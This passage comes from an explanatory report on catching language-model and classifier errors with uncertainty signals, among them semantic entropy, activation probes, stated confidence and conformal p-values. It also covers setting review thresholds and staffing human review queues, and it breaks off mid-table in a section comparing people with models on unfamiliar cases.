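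Some suppliers do not provide token probabilities. One workaround is to run the finished answer through a separate open model and use that model's probabilities. But *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which can mislead if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

### Early tests on summaries and translations

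The usual score built from token probabilities is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Less probable text has higher perplexity. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.71 and the perplexity is 1.41.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested perplexity on a model they had trained to summarise BBC news articles. "Unfamiliar" had a clear meaning here because the model had learned its task from one known dataset. The AUROC for distinguishing CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from BBC articles was 42.4%, worse than guessing, because the model tended to give its summaries of the unfamiliar articles higher probability. One of its failures on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Such a stock phrase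 may well have a high probability, although the experiment did not test this.

Embedding distance worked much better. Ren and colleagues averaged the activations in the model's last layer over all the tokens of a summary. They scored this average with a version of the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to general web text from the distance to the BBC training summaries. The AUROC rose to 95.8% on CNN and the *Daily Mail* and was above 99% on informal stories and dialogues.

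In a translation test, the same approach failed on one collection, the legal texts, where no score had an AUROC above about 51%. These texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other collection did. The failure did little harm because the model translated them well, which puts them in the "novel and right" box of the table.

Ren and colleagues also tested how well each score predicted people's ratings of summary quality. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. They call withholding outputs with poor scores "selective generation".

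| Score | BBC articles only | All sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Embedding distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On familiar articles, distance barely predicted quality, while perplexity was somewhat useful. Feature distance and softmax confidence differ in a similar way on images. Even the combined score predicted quality only moderately well.

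### Semantic entropy

Token probability is a flawed way to catch errors because it can make an answer look uncertain when only the wording varies. If asked for the capital of France, a model might spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so no single wording is very probable even though all three mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on a range of models and subjects, measures uncertainty about the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. It targets what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may change each time the model is asked. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

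The method has three steps. A program first asks the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to vary. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, which a second language model judges. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. If five of the ten answers are KRAS G12C, three are KRAS G12D and two name another protein, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. The entropy ranges from 0 bits when all ten answers mean the same thing, however much the wording varies, to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, when all ten differ in meaning.

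This version, called discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights the groups by token probability, and the two performed about equally well. Both resemble the disagreement score of an ensemble, except that all the answers come from one model.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real search queries and simple maths problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0% for finding wrong answers, compared with 69.1% for the entropy of the token sequences, which ignores meaning, and 69.8% for P(True). P(True) is the probability that the model replies "True" when given several of its own answers and asked whether one of them is true.

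The grouping step can go wrong. When one model was asked several times about the launch of a television service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The program put them in separate groups and flagged the answer, although the difference probably did not matter. An organisation has to decide which differences change the meaning. For a drug dose, "5 mg" and "5 mg twice a day" must not end up in the same group.

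### When the same error comes back every time

If all ten answers are the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero and the error is not flagged. More samples do not help if the model gives the wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address errors of this kind, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. Confident errors like these also limit image alarms.

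Entropy can also miss errors that are nearly consistent. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. The chance that all ten samples give that answer, making the entropy zero, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If nine give it and one differs, the entropy is 0.47 bits, the same as if the nine were right and the one were wrong, because the score measures only how much the answers vary.

Long answers need more work because they contain many claims. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. They then computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes another version, which sorts 25 responses to the same prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do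 neither.

Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much computing time as generating the original one. Grouping them takes 18 entailment checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ, because each comparison runs in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that takes much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations. Because the classifier learns to predict semantic entropy, it probably also misses consistent errors.

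Results also vary with the model and the questions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy with a small Llama model had an AUROC of 76.9% on one benchmark and 54.0% on another. On the second benchmark, an average of 96% of accepted answers were wrong across all cut-offs, so replacing the model would help more than adding an alarm.

### Probes and stated confidence on other topics

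A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple one that works before the model has written anything. They recorded the activations in one layer at the last token of each question, then averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ_true) and incorrectly (μ_false). The score of a new question with activations h is its position along the line between the two averages:

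score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ_true − μ_false and μ is the midpoint

A low score predicts a wrong answer. An alarm could therefore send a question to a person before the model answers it.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a classifier that used only an embedding of the question from a separate model. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six open models:

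| Questions | Question classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (familiar to both classifiers) | 75.9% | 58.0% | 82.6% |
| Birth years of notable people | 58.3% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Countries of cities | 67.2% | 69.4% | 88.0% |
| Olympic medals | 56.8% | 66.5% | 77.0% |
| Simple sums | 44.9% | 91.3% | 83.5% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 57.3% | 59.8% | 49.9% |

The probe and the question classifier had not been trained on the other subjects, though the language model may have been. The question classifier had learned which trivia questions were hard, which helped little on other subjects. The probe did better on factual subjects, but on school maths problems it was little or no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 49.9% and 60.1% across the six models.

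Stated confidence was the best score for simple sums on this model, but it was often close to guessing on the other five. It is easy to obtain from any chatbot, so an organisation may be tempted to rely on it without testing it.

Farquhar and colleagues had found that a similar probe got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. They used the model's last layer, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, usually between the middle and the end. This may explain part of the difference in results, but the models and questions also differed.

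The probe still gave some wrong answers high scores. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this answer had one of the highest scores among the model's wrong answers. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" had very low scores, but flagging these helps a reviewer little, because the reply already shows that someone else has to find the answer.

Probes can detect errors in maths if they are trained on maths. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on a small Qwen model detected errors with an AUROC of about 95% in a test of just 100 maths problems, and training on 20 problems was almost enough to reach that level. The probe gave a high error score to one wrong answer in which the model had stated high confidence, so it can catch errors that stated confidence misses. But probes trained and tested on ARC, a set of commonsense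 reasoning questions, reached an AUROC of only 63% to 69%.

Anyone using a probe should therefore collect marked answers from the same kind of work the model will do. The trivia probe performed well with as few as 160 examples, so the marking is manageable. They should test the probe again if the work changes, for example when a helpdesk starts to take questions about invoices.

When a model reasons at length before answering, it is harder to predict from the question alone whether its answer will be correct. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict whether the majority answer from five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B would be correct. With the model at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 64% and a small neural network had 76%. The neural network did not outperform the linear probe on every task.

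A reviewer reading a long chain of reasoning would also like to know where it went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested two probes for this purpose, and both scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs. Marking errors can distort such tests. The study's stored labels counted some correct answers as wrong, such as "true" when the answer key had "yes". Reading a sample of the supposed errors before testing an alarm on text can reveal this kind of mislabeling.

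### A test on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

In September 2026, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested uncertainty signals on closed models, the newest from April 2026, in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. The task was a puzzle in which a person sees the target pattern and describes a piece, and the AI model has to pick it out of 24 similar pieces and place it.

GPT-4.1 gave the token naming its chosen piece an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. When the researchers asked the model, in a separate request, to divide 100% of probability among the pieces, its confidence averaged 55%, which was much better calibrated. However, this stated confidence was no better than the token probability at separating right placements from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 64.8% against 64.4%.

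Token probabilities were not available for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so Poelitz and colleagues compared the models on the entropy of their stated beliefs. The AUROC of this entropy for finding wrong placements was between about 55% and 67%, depending on the model and on whether it received the pieces as pictures or text. A rule that flagged every placement with above-median entropy would catch 57% to 68% of the errors but also flag 41% to 48% of the correct placements.

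Entropy rose when the instructions became vaguer, but it hardly changed when the researchers added look-alike pieces, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. The models often put most of their probability on a look-alike instead of dividing it among the similar pieces. The classifier that labelled a fox as a dog failed in much the same way.

### Hedges and their effect on readers

Poelitz and colleagues then studied whether people make better judgements when a message contains a hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt. They showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked them to rate how likely each move was to be right, from 0 to 100, and to say whether they would accept it. Each person saw one of five versions. The rating gap in the table is the average rating for right moves minus the average for wrong ones, so a larger gap means better judgement.

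| Version | Rating gap | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | −0.1 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece added | 16.8 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 27.7 | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model's entropy was high | 8.8 | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 26.6 | 30.1% | 64.8% |

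The researchers, not GPT-4.1, added the hedges in both versions. For the version with the 27.7-point gap, they knew which moves were wrong and put hedges on about half of those and on none of the right ones. No one could build an alarm that relies on knowing this. For the 8.8-point version, they added the same wording wherever the entropy of the model's stated belief passed a threshold.

Much of the benefit also came from the description, which let people compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for. Description alone produced a gap of 16.8 points. Adding the perfectly targeted hedges widened the gap by 10.9 points. That increase was not statistically significant, but the fall in accepted errors was. Adding the entropy-based hedges instead narrowed the gap, though not significantly.

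The entropy signal was especially poor on the moves in this experiment. The model's stated confidence separated right moves from wrong ones with an AUROC of 50%, compared with 64.8% on the full set. Of the 42 moves that received an entropy-based hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the experiment. The result therefore reflects hedges placed almost at random, and a better detector might do more good.

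People responded to the misplaced hedges, accepting 49% of the right moves that carried one, compared with 87% of the same moves without it. The catch rate, meaning the share of errors they declined to accept, was 59% for flagged errors (h1) and 38% for unflagged ones (h2). Without hedges, the rates for the same two groups were 43% and 44%. Automation bias would produce a drop like the one from 44% to 38%, but with about 42 people per version it could easily be chance. Participants also judged recordings and were not affected by the outcome.

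### Coloured marks on doubtful figures

Unlike a hedge, which casts doubt on a whole message, a coloured mark can point to a single number. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested such marks in a randomised experiment with 120 people, reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Participants used a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. One group saw answers without colour. A second saw a measurement in red if its token probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green.

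On the hard task, where the tool tended to make a mistake, 26% of people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red marks alone and 58% of those with red and green marks. Accuracy on the two easier tasks was high in all three groups. The marks worked mainly by getting people to search again. Among those who had asked for the full comparison in one query, 15 of 31 people with marks made a useful follow-up search on the hard task, compared with 2 of 19 people without them.

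To make the marks informative, the researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so red marks mostly fell on likely errors. A second search also returned the correct figures, which made checking unusually useful. Outside the experiment, the same model might repeat its mistake, so a reader needs another source to check against.

Even with the marks, fewer than 60% of people got the hard task right. In an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar task right, though that experiment compared the search engine with a different language model.

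A standing notice that the AI can make mistakes doesn't show which answers to check, though it is easier to provide than any of these signals. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people notice and check AI errors, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with such a warning as without it. Source citations and visible inconsistencies more reliably reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that citations help because they make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation on its own can make people trust right and wrong answers alike.

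## Setting the threshold and staffing the review queue

A hedge or a coloured mark makes little extra work for readers, but sending a case for review takes up a reviewer's time, and a long queue delays every case in it. An organisation therefore has to consider both the consequences of errors and the number of reviewers when it chooses the threshold.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, C the cost of a wrong answer, r the cost of a review, and q the probability that the reviewer's decision is wrong. The expected cost is pC without a review and r + qC with one, so a review is worthwhile when

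pC > r + qC, or p > r/C + q

If an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.02 + 0.10, or 12%. A case with a 15% chance of error has an expected cost of 15 without a review and 12 with one. At 8%, the review would cost more than it saves.

This is a version of Chow's rule for the reject option. In its simplest form, a system declines to answer when the probability of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. That threshold would be 2% here, so most of the 12% comes from the reviewer's mistakes. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, explains that a newer approach, learning to defer, arose because confidence-based rejection ignores how well the human performs. If reviewers also struggle with the hardest cases and get 30% of them wrong, the threshold for those cases is 32%.

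In the rule, q is the same whether the model was right or wrong, as if the reviewer decided from scratch. A reviewer who sees the model's answer might correct 70% of its errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct answers. A review then saves 70p on average but adds 2(1 − p) in new errors, and the review itself costs 2, so it is worthwhile when p exceeds about 5.6%. An organisation should measure both rates on its own reviewers before it sets the threshold.

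### Turning a score into an error probability

Nobody can compare an energy of −7 or a Mahalanobis distance of 40 with 12%. Engineers first have to collect cases with checked answers, group them by detector score, and count the errors in each group. With 2,000 checked cases, the result might look like this:

| Detector score | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 1,600 | 48 | 3% |
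| Next 10% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Next 5% | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Highest 5% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Under the 12% rule, the alarm should flag the top two groups, a tenth of all cases. The common practice of setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass would miss most of the group with a 14% error rate. That group's error rate is uncertain, because 14 errors in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 22%. Logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve through all 2,000 cases, gives a steadier estimate and can combine several scores.

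Even a score that looks like a probability needs this step. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, had small Qwen language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, when all 20 answers matched, they were right 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. A system that treated full agreement as certainty would send none of these answers for review. The 12% rule would send all of them to a person, because their error rates were 21% and 32%.

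Saketos and colleagues also simulated the effect of treating agreement as the probability of being right. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracy at every confidence level. On MedMCQA, this shortcut led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best method that learned the accuracies from reviews. On two sets of maths problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, it was competitive with one of the learning methods.

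Like any calibration, the conversion is valid only for the population the checked cases came from. Pearson therefore proposes a fraud-detection system that sends cases outside the training distribution straight to human reviewers and uses estimated error probabilities for the rest. This works better for new classes than for covariate shift, because many of the model's answers may still be right under covariate shift.

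### Base rates

A detector can do well on a test with equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs and still produce mostly false alarms (flags on familiar inputs) in practice, because novel inputs are usually rare. The table assumes 10,000 cases a day, a detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs and half of novel ones, and two minutes per review.

| Share of cases that are novel | Novel cases flagged | Familiar cases flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are novel | Review time |
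|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 505 | 1% | 17 hours |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 545 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 30% | 1,500 | 350 | 1,850 | 81% | 62 hours |

When 1% of inputs are novel, reviewers open ten familiar cases for every novel one. When only 0.1% are novel, they open a hundred familiar cases for every novel one, but their total workload hardly changes because almost all of it comes from familiar inputs. Reducing the workload much would require a lower false-alarm rate.

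The cost rule depends on the share of flagged answers that are wrong, not the share that are novel. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the model is wrong on every novel case and on 5% of familiar cases, and that the detector flags familiar cases at random. At 1% novel, about 75 of the 545 flagged answers are wrong, or 14%, which is just above the 12% threshold. The alarm therefore saves a little money, about 935 a day in the same units. If the novel share falls to 0.1% and the detector threshold stays the same, only 6% of flagged answers are wrong, and reviewing them costs about 3,060 a day more than leaving them alone.

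Cases just above the threshold usually have a lower error rate than the most extreme ones, so an organisation should check their error rate separately. They may not be worth reviewing even when the average across all flagged cases is above 12%.

Tests with artificially many errors therefore overstate the share of flags that will be right in the review queue. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI models to flag mistakes in reports written by radiologists. Here the AI checked human work, but the same arithmetic applies when humans check AI outputs. In an early test with 127 planted errors in 200 reports, 64.4% of the flags from the best model, DeepSeek-R1, were right. On 800 real reports, it found 117 true errors and 56.5% of its flags were right, which implies about 90 false alarms. The real reports contained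 far fewer known errors per report, but this was not the only difference between the tests. By then the model also had worked examples in its prompt, which had raised its detection rate in an earlier stage.

### Novelty arrives in bursts

Novel inputs often arrive together because they have a common cause, such as a new scanner, an outbreak or a change in the weather. If each of the 10,000 cases instead had an independent 1% chance of being novel, the number of flags would stay between about 500 and 590 on most days. Three reviewers who each spent six and a half hours on the queue could clear 585 a day, so they would seldom fall far behind.

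A single day with 30% novel cases would leave this team with 1,265 unreviewed flags. Once the flow returned to normal, the team could clear only 40 more flags than arrived each day, so the backlog would last about a month. With a fourth reviewer, it would last about five days. Recovery time depends mostly on spare capacity, even though that capacity looks wasteful on an ordinary day.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had such a day on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and describes videos of the cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

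Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the outage produced what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and in some cases the slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo then paused service in the area and told the cars to pull over.

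The company confirms the point that matters for staffing, which is that one outside event caused many cars to request help at the same time. The account does not give the number of requests or the waiting times, so it does not show how far demand exceeded the available staff. It also does not explain what triggers a car's request for a check, which may not be an out-of-distribution score.

Delays can also make the remaining cases harder. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam might require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as an independent case. Hospital reviewers could face a milder form of this problem if a faulty scanner produced 300 flags. It would be better for them to recognise the common fault than to puzzle over each image separately.

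Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road. Its remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This information should lower p in the cost rule for these cases, so fewer of them need a person. A hospital could similarly check a sample of X-rays from a new machine and use the error rate to set a separate threshold for that machine.

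### Thresholds that respond to the queue

When reviewers are busy, flagging one more case delays others. The cost rule can include this as an extra term, w, the expected cost of the delay that the case adds:

pC > r + qC + w

With the earlier costs, the threshold is 12% when the queue is empty. It rises to 17% when the queue is long enough for w to reach 5, and to 32% when w reaches 20.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They explain that social media platforms typically send a post to a person when its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. Because these thresholds don't adjust to the number of borderline posts or available reviewers, the queue overflows at some times and reviewers have time to spare at others.

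Their method, BACID, sends a post for review only if the loss that review could prevent, multiplied by a weight, is at least the number of similar posts already waiting. For example, suppose leaving a post to the model would cause an expected loss of 2 an hour for ten hours, or 20 in total. With a weight of 0.5, BACID would send the post for review only if ten or fewer similar posts were waiting.

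Lykouris and Weng tested BACID in a simulation where the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. Even nine reviewers could finish only three-quarters of the posts that arrived. BACID's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark with the same limited staff, while the methods that ignored the queue did much worse. One of these methods adjusted to the known arrival rates and staffing levels, so a good staffing forecast did not make up for ignoring the number of posts waiting.

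Saketos and colleagues derive a similar rule for language models by comparing the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review plus the cost of the future delay it causes. In their main experiment, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting case cost 0.03 per round. Reviewers had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. If reviews caused no delay, a review would be worthwhile when the chance of error was above 25%. The expected wait alone raises this threshold to at least 30.6% when no other cases are waiting, and the threshold rises further as the queue grows. When reviewers finished every case before the next one arrived, tracking the queue brought no benefit.

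Both methods assume that reviewers are always right. A real team under pressure may make more mistakes, which would raise q as well as w.

Both teams also had to account for missing feedback, because only human review shows whether an answer was right. If a few early reviews make a type of case look safe, the system may stop sending such cases to people and never detect the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for posts whose labels would be most informative. In one of their simulations, a method without this reserve never sent a type of post for review, even though it was harmful 95% of the time.

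A team with fixed hours could also rank each day's cases by error probability and work down the list until time runs out. Pearson instead divides each batch among the model and several experts to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit.

Unreviewed cases may still be unsafe. During a burst, a queue-aware threshold lets more doubtful answers through when the model may be making more errors. If those errors are too dangerous to accept, the organisation has to stop the model from answering, as Waymo stopped its cars, or bring in more reviewers.

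### Capping false alarms with conformal p-values

An organisation that cannot estimate error probabilities may still want to know how many familiar cases its alarm will flag. Conformal p-values provide this for any detector score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from a calibration set of n familiar cases that the detector did not learn from. For a new case, they count the calibration cases that look at least as unusual:

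p-value = (1 + number of calibration cases with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration X-rays, of which 29 score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. An alarm that flags every p-value of 0.05 or less would flag this X-ray. If the new case is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds for any distribution of scores. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the p-value can never be as low as 0.05, so the alarm would never go off.

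The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the organisation might have drawn. Bates and colleagues stress that this may not reassure someone who has only one. With 999 calibration cases, the actual rate would usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 cases, it could easily be 2% or 10%, which means roughly 200 or 1,000 false alarms among the 9,900 familiar cases in the example.

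A slightly stricter cut-off gives a stronger guarantee on the false-alarm rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a cut-off that keeps this rate below a target with a stated probability. With 999 calibration cases, flagging p-values up to 0.041 instead of 0.05 keeps the rate at or below 5% for about nine in ten calibration sets.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. A score drawn at random would meet it, flagging 5% of familiar cases, but would also flag only 5% of novel ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) likewise notes that a weak detector's p-values can be valid but uninformative.

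Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most flags can be false alarms. In the example, 91% of flags fall on familiar cases. To limit that share, Bates and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. They suggest this for settings such as fraud detection, where someone has to follow up each flag. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values in a batch of m cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the permitted false discovery rate, and flags the first k cases.

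For a batch of 10,000 cases and a permitted false-alarm share of 10%, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k/100,000. The smallest possible p-value with 999 calibration cases is 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 cases reach it. If novel inputs are rare and the score is weak, the alarm stays within the permitted share mainly because it rarely flags anything. The organisation then needs a better score, a larger calibration set or a higher tolerance for false alarms.

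### The assumption that a shift breaks

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that a familiar new case must be like a random draw from the same pile as the calibration cases. A hospital that calibrates the detector on images from one machine and then buys another breaks this assumption. If the new images score slightly higher, the alarm may flag 20% of them instead of 5%, even if the model is still accurate on them.

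*Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) explains that reweighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee, but only if the organisation knows how the population has changed. Suppose half the calibration patients were over 65, but 80% of current patients are. Each older calibration patient then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each younger one gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. These weights work if age is the only thing that changed.

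*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one about 90% of the time. On validation data, the sets included the right answer between 84% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. After the shift caused by COVID-19, the range was 12% to 100%. Standard tests detected a shift in every task, but they could not distinguish the tasks where the 90% guarantee collapsed from those where it held.

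When the inputs have not changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a sudden excess of low values is a warning. But a steady number of flags does not establish that the inputs are the same as before. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that a drastic change can leave the p-values evenly spread, even with a score based on full knowledge of the original data. Its example is a mathematical construction and does not show how often this happens.

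### Capping missed novel inputs

In safety-critical work, missing a novel case can matter more than raising a false alarm. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) aim to keep the share of novel inputs that pass unflagged below a limit such as 5%. The "false positives" in the title are these misses, because they treat "familiar" as the positive result.

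People review every case at first. The system records the scores of the cases they judge novel and estimates what share of novel inputs would pass unflagged at each possible threshold. It adds a safety margin, which shrinks as more novel cases come in. Once the estimate plus the margin is below 5% for some threshold, the system starts to let cases pass. People continue to check a random sample of the unflagged cases, 20% in the experiments, and the system counts each novel case in this sample five times to make up for the cases nobody checked.

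In a test with simulated scores, people had to review an average of 1,770 cases before any could pass without review when 20% of inputs were novel, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both averages include about 354 novel cases, which suggests that the wait depends on how long it takes to collect that many. If 1% of inputs were novel, a similar system would need about 35,000 full reviews, or 1,180 hours at two minutes each. At 0.1%, it would need ten times as many.

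Keeping misses under the limit can also take many hours of review. The detector in the base-rate example finds half of novel inputs while flagging 5% of familiar ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, finding 95% of novel inputs would mean flagging half of the familiar ones. With the 20% sample of unflagged cases included, reviewers would spend 200 hours a day on about 6,000 of the 10,000 daily cases. The usual alternative is to accept the misses. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, note that thresholds set to pass 95% of familiar images missed between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar ones in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests.

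This guarantee can also fail after a shift, but only one that changes the scores of novel inputs. The miss rate stays the same if familiar inputs change or novelty becomes more common, although the workload may grow. It can change if a new kind of novel input appears, such as a disease whose X-rays look nearly normal. Vishwakarma and colleagues handle such changes by estimating the miss rate from recent novel cases only. With a short window, their method detects a change sooner but needs a wider safety margin, which means more reviews. Their most cautious version returns to reviewing everything when it detects a change, possibly in the middle of a burst.

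Yamada and colleagues extend the method by using the novel cases that people find to retrain the detector score as well as to move the threshold. This can reduce the number of familiar cases sent to review. The miss rate can still exceed the limit for a while after a change, and the method relies on reviewers to label novel cases correctly.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

The calculations so far use a fixed error rate for the reviewer, but that rate may depend on how often the alarm is wrong. People who have seen many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. A reviewer who must check every flagged case may still open it expecting to find nothing wrong.

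In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies of automated diagnostic aids and estimated that people would do better without an aid if its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, perhaps because they relied on the aid to keep up with their other tasks.

Reliability in this research usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including those where it raises no flag, so the 70% doesn't apply to the share of flags that are right. The alarm in the base-rate example correctly classifies 9,455 of 10,000 cases as familiar or novel, which makes it almost 95% reliable, although only 9% of its flags are on novel cases. An alarm that never went off would be 99% reliable. The crossover is therefore of little use as a target for rare events.

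Later evidence also casts doubt on how general the cry-wolf effect is. In 2009 Wickens and other colleagues studied 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of possible collisions, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true ones or took longer to respond. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The result may not carry over to a review queue, because controllers watch the aircraft continuously and can judge an alert for themselves, whereas a reviewer who sees only flagged cases knows little about them beforehand.

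If frequent false alarms make reviewers less careful, a lower threshold can reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose a low threshold flags 60% of the model's errors, but reviewers tired of false alarms correct only half of those, or 30% of all errors. A higher threshold might flag only 45% of errors but leave reviewers attentive enough to correct 80% of those, or 36% of all errors. An organisation can test for this by trying several thresholds and slipping cases with known errors into the queue at each one.

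## Handing a flagged case to a reviewer

The cost rule for reviews depends on q, the reviewer's chance of error. An organisation should measure q on flagged cases, because a reviewer who is reliable on everyday cases may be little better than the model on flagged ones.

### Do people beat the model on unfamiliar cases?

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, compared people with simple models on three tasks. The first was to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and the second was to predict whether they would reoffend within two years. The third was to pick a person's profession out of five from a short online biography. To create cases unfamiliar to the models, the researchers excluded from training defendants under 25 in the first task, defendants under 26 in the second,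 and biographies shorter than 281 characters in the third. The table gives the accuracy of people working without help and of the model.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
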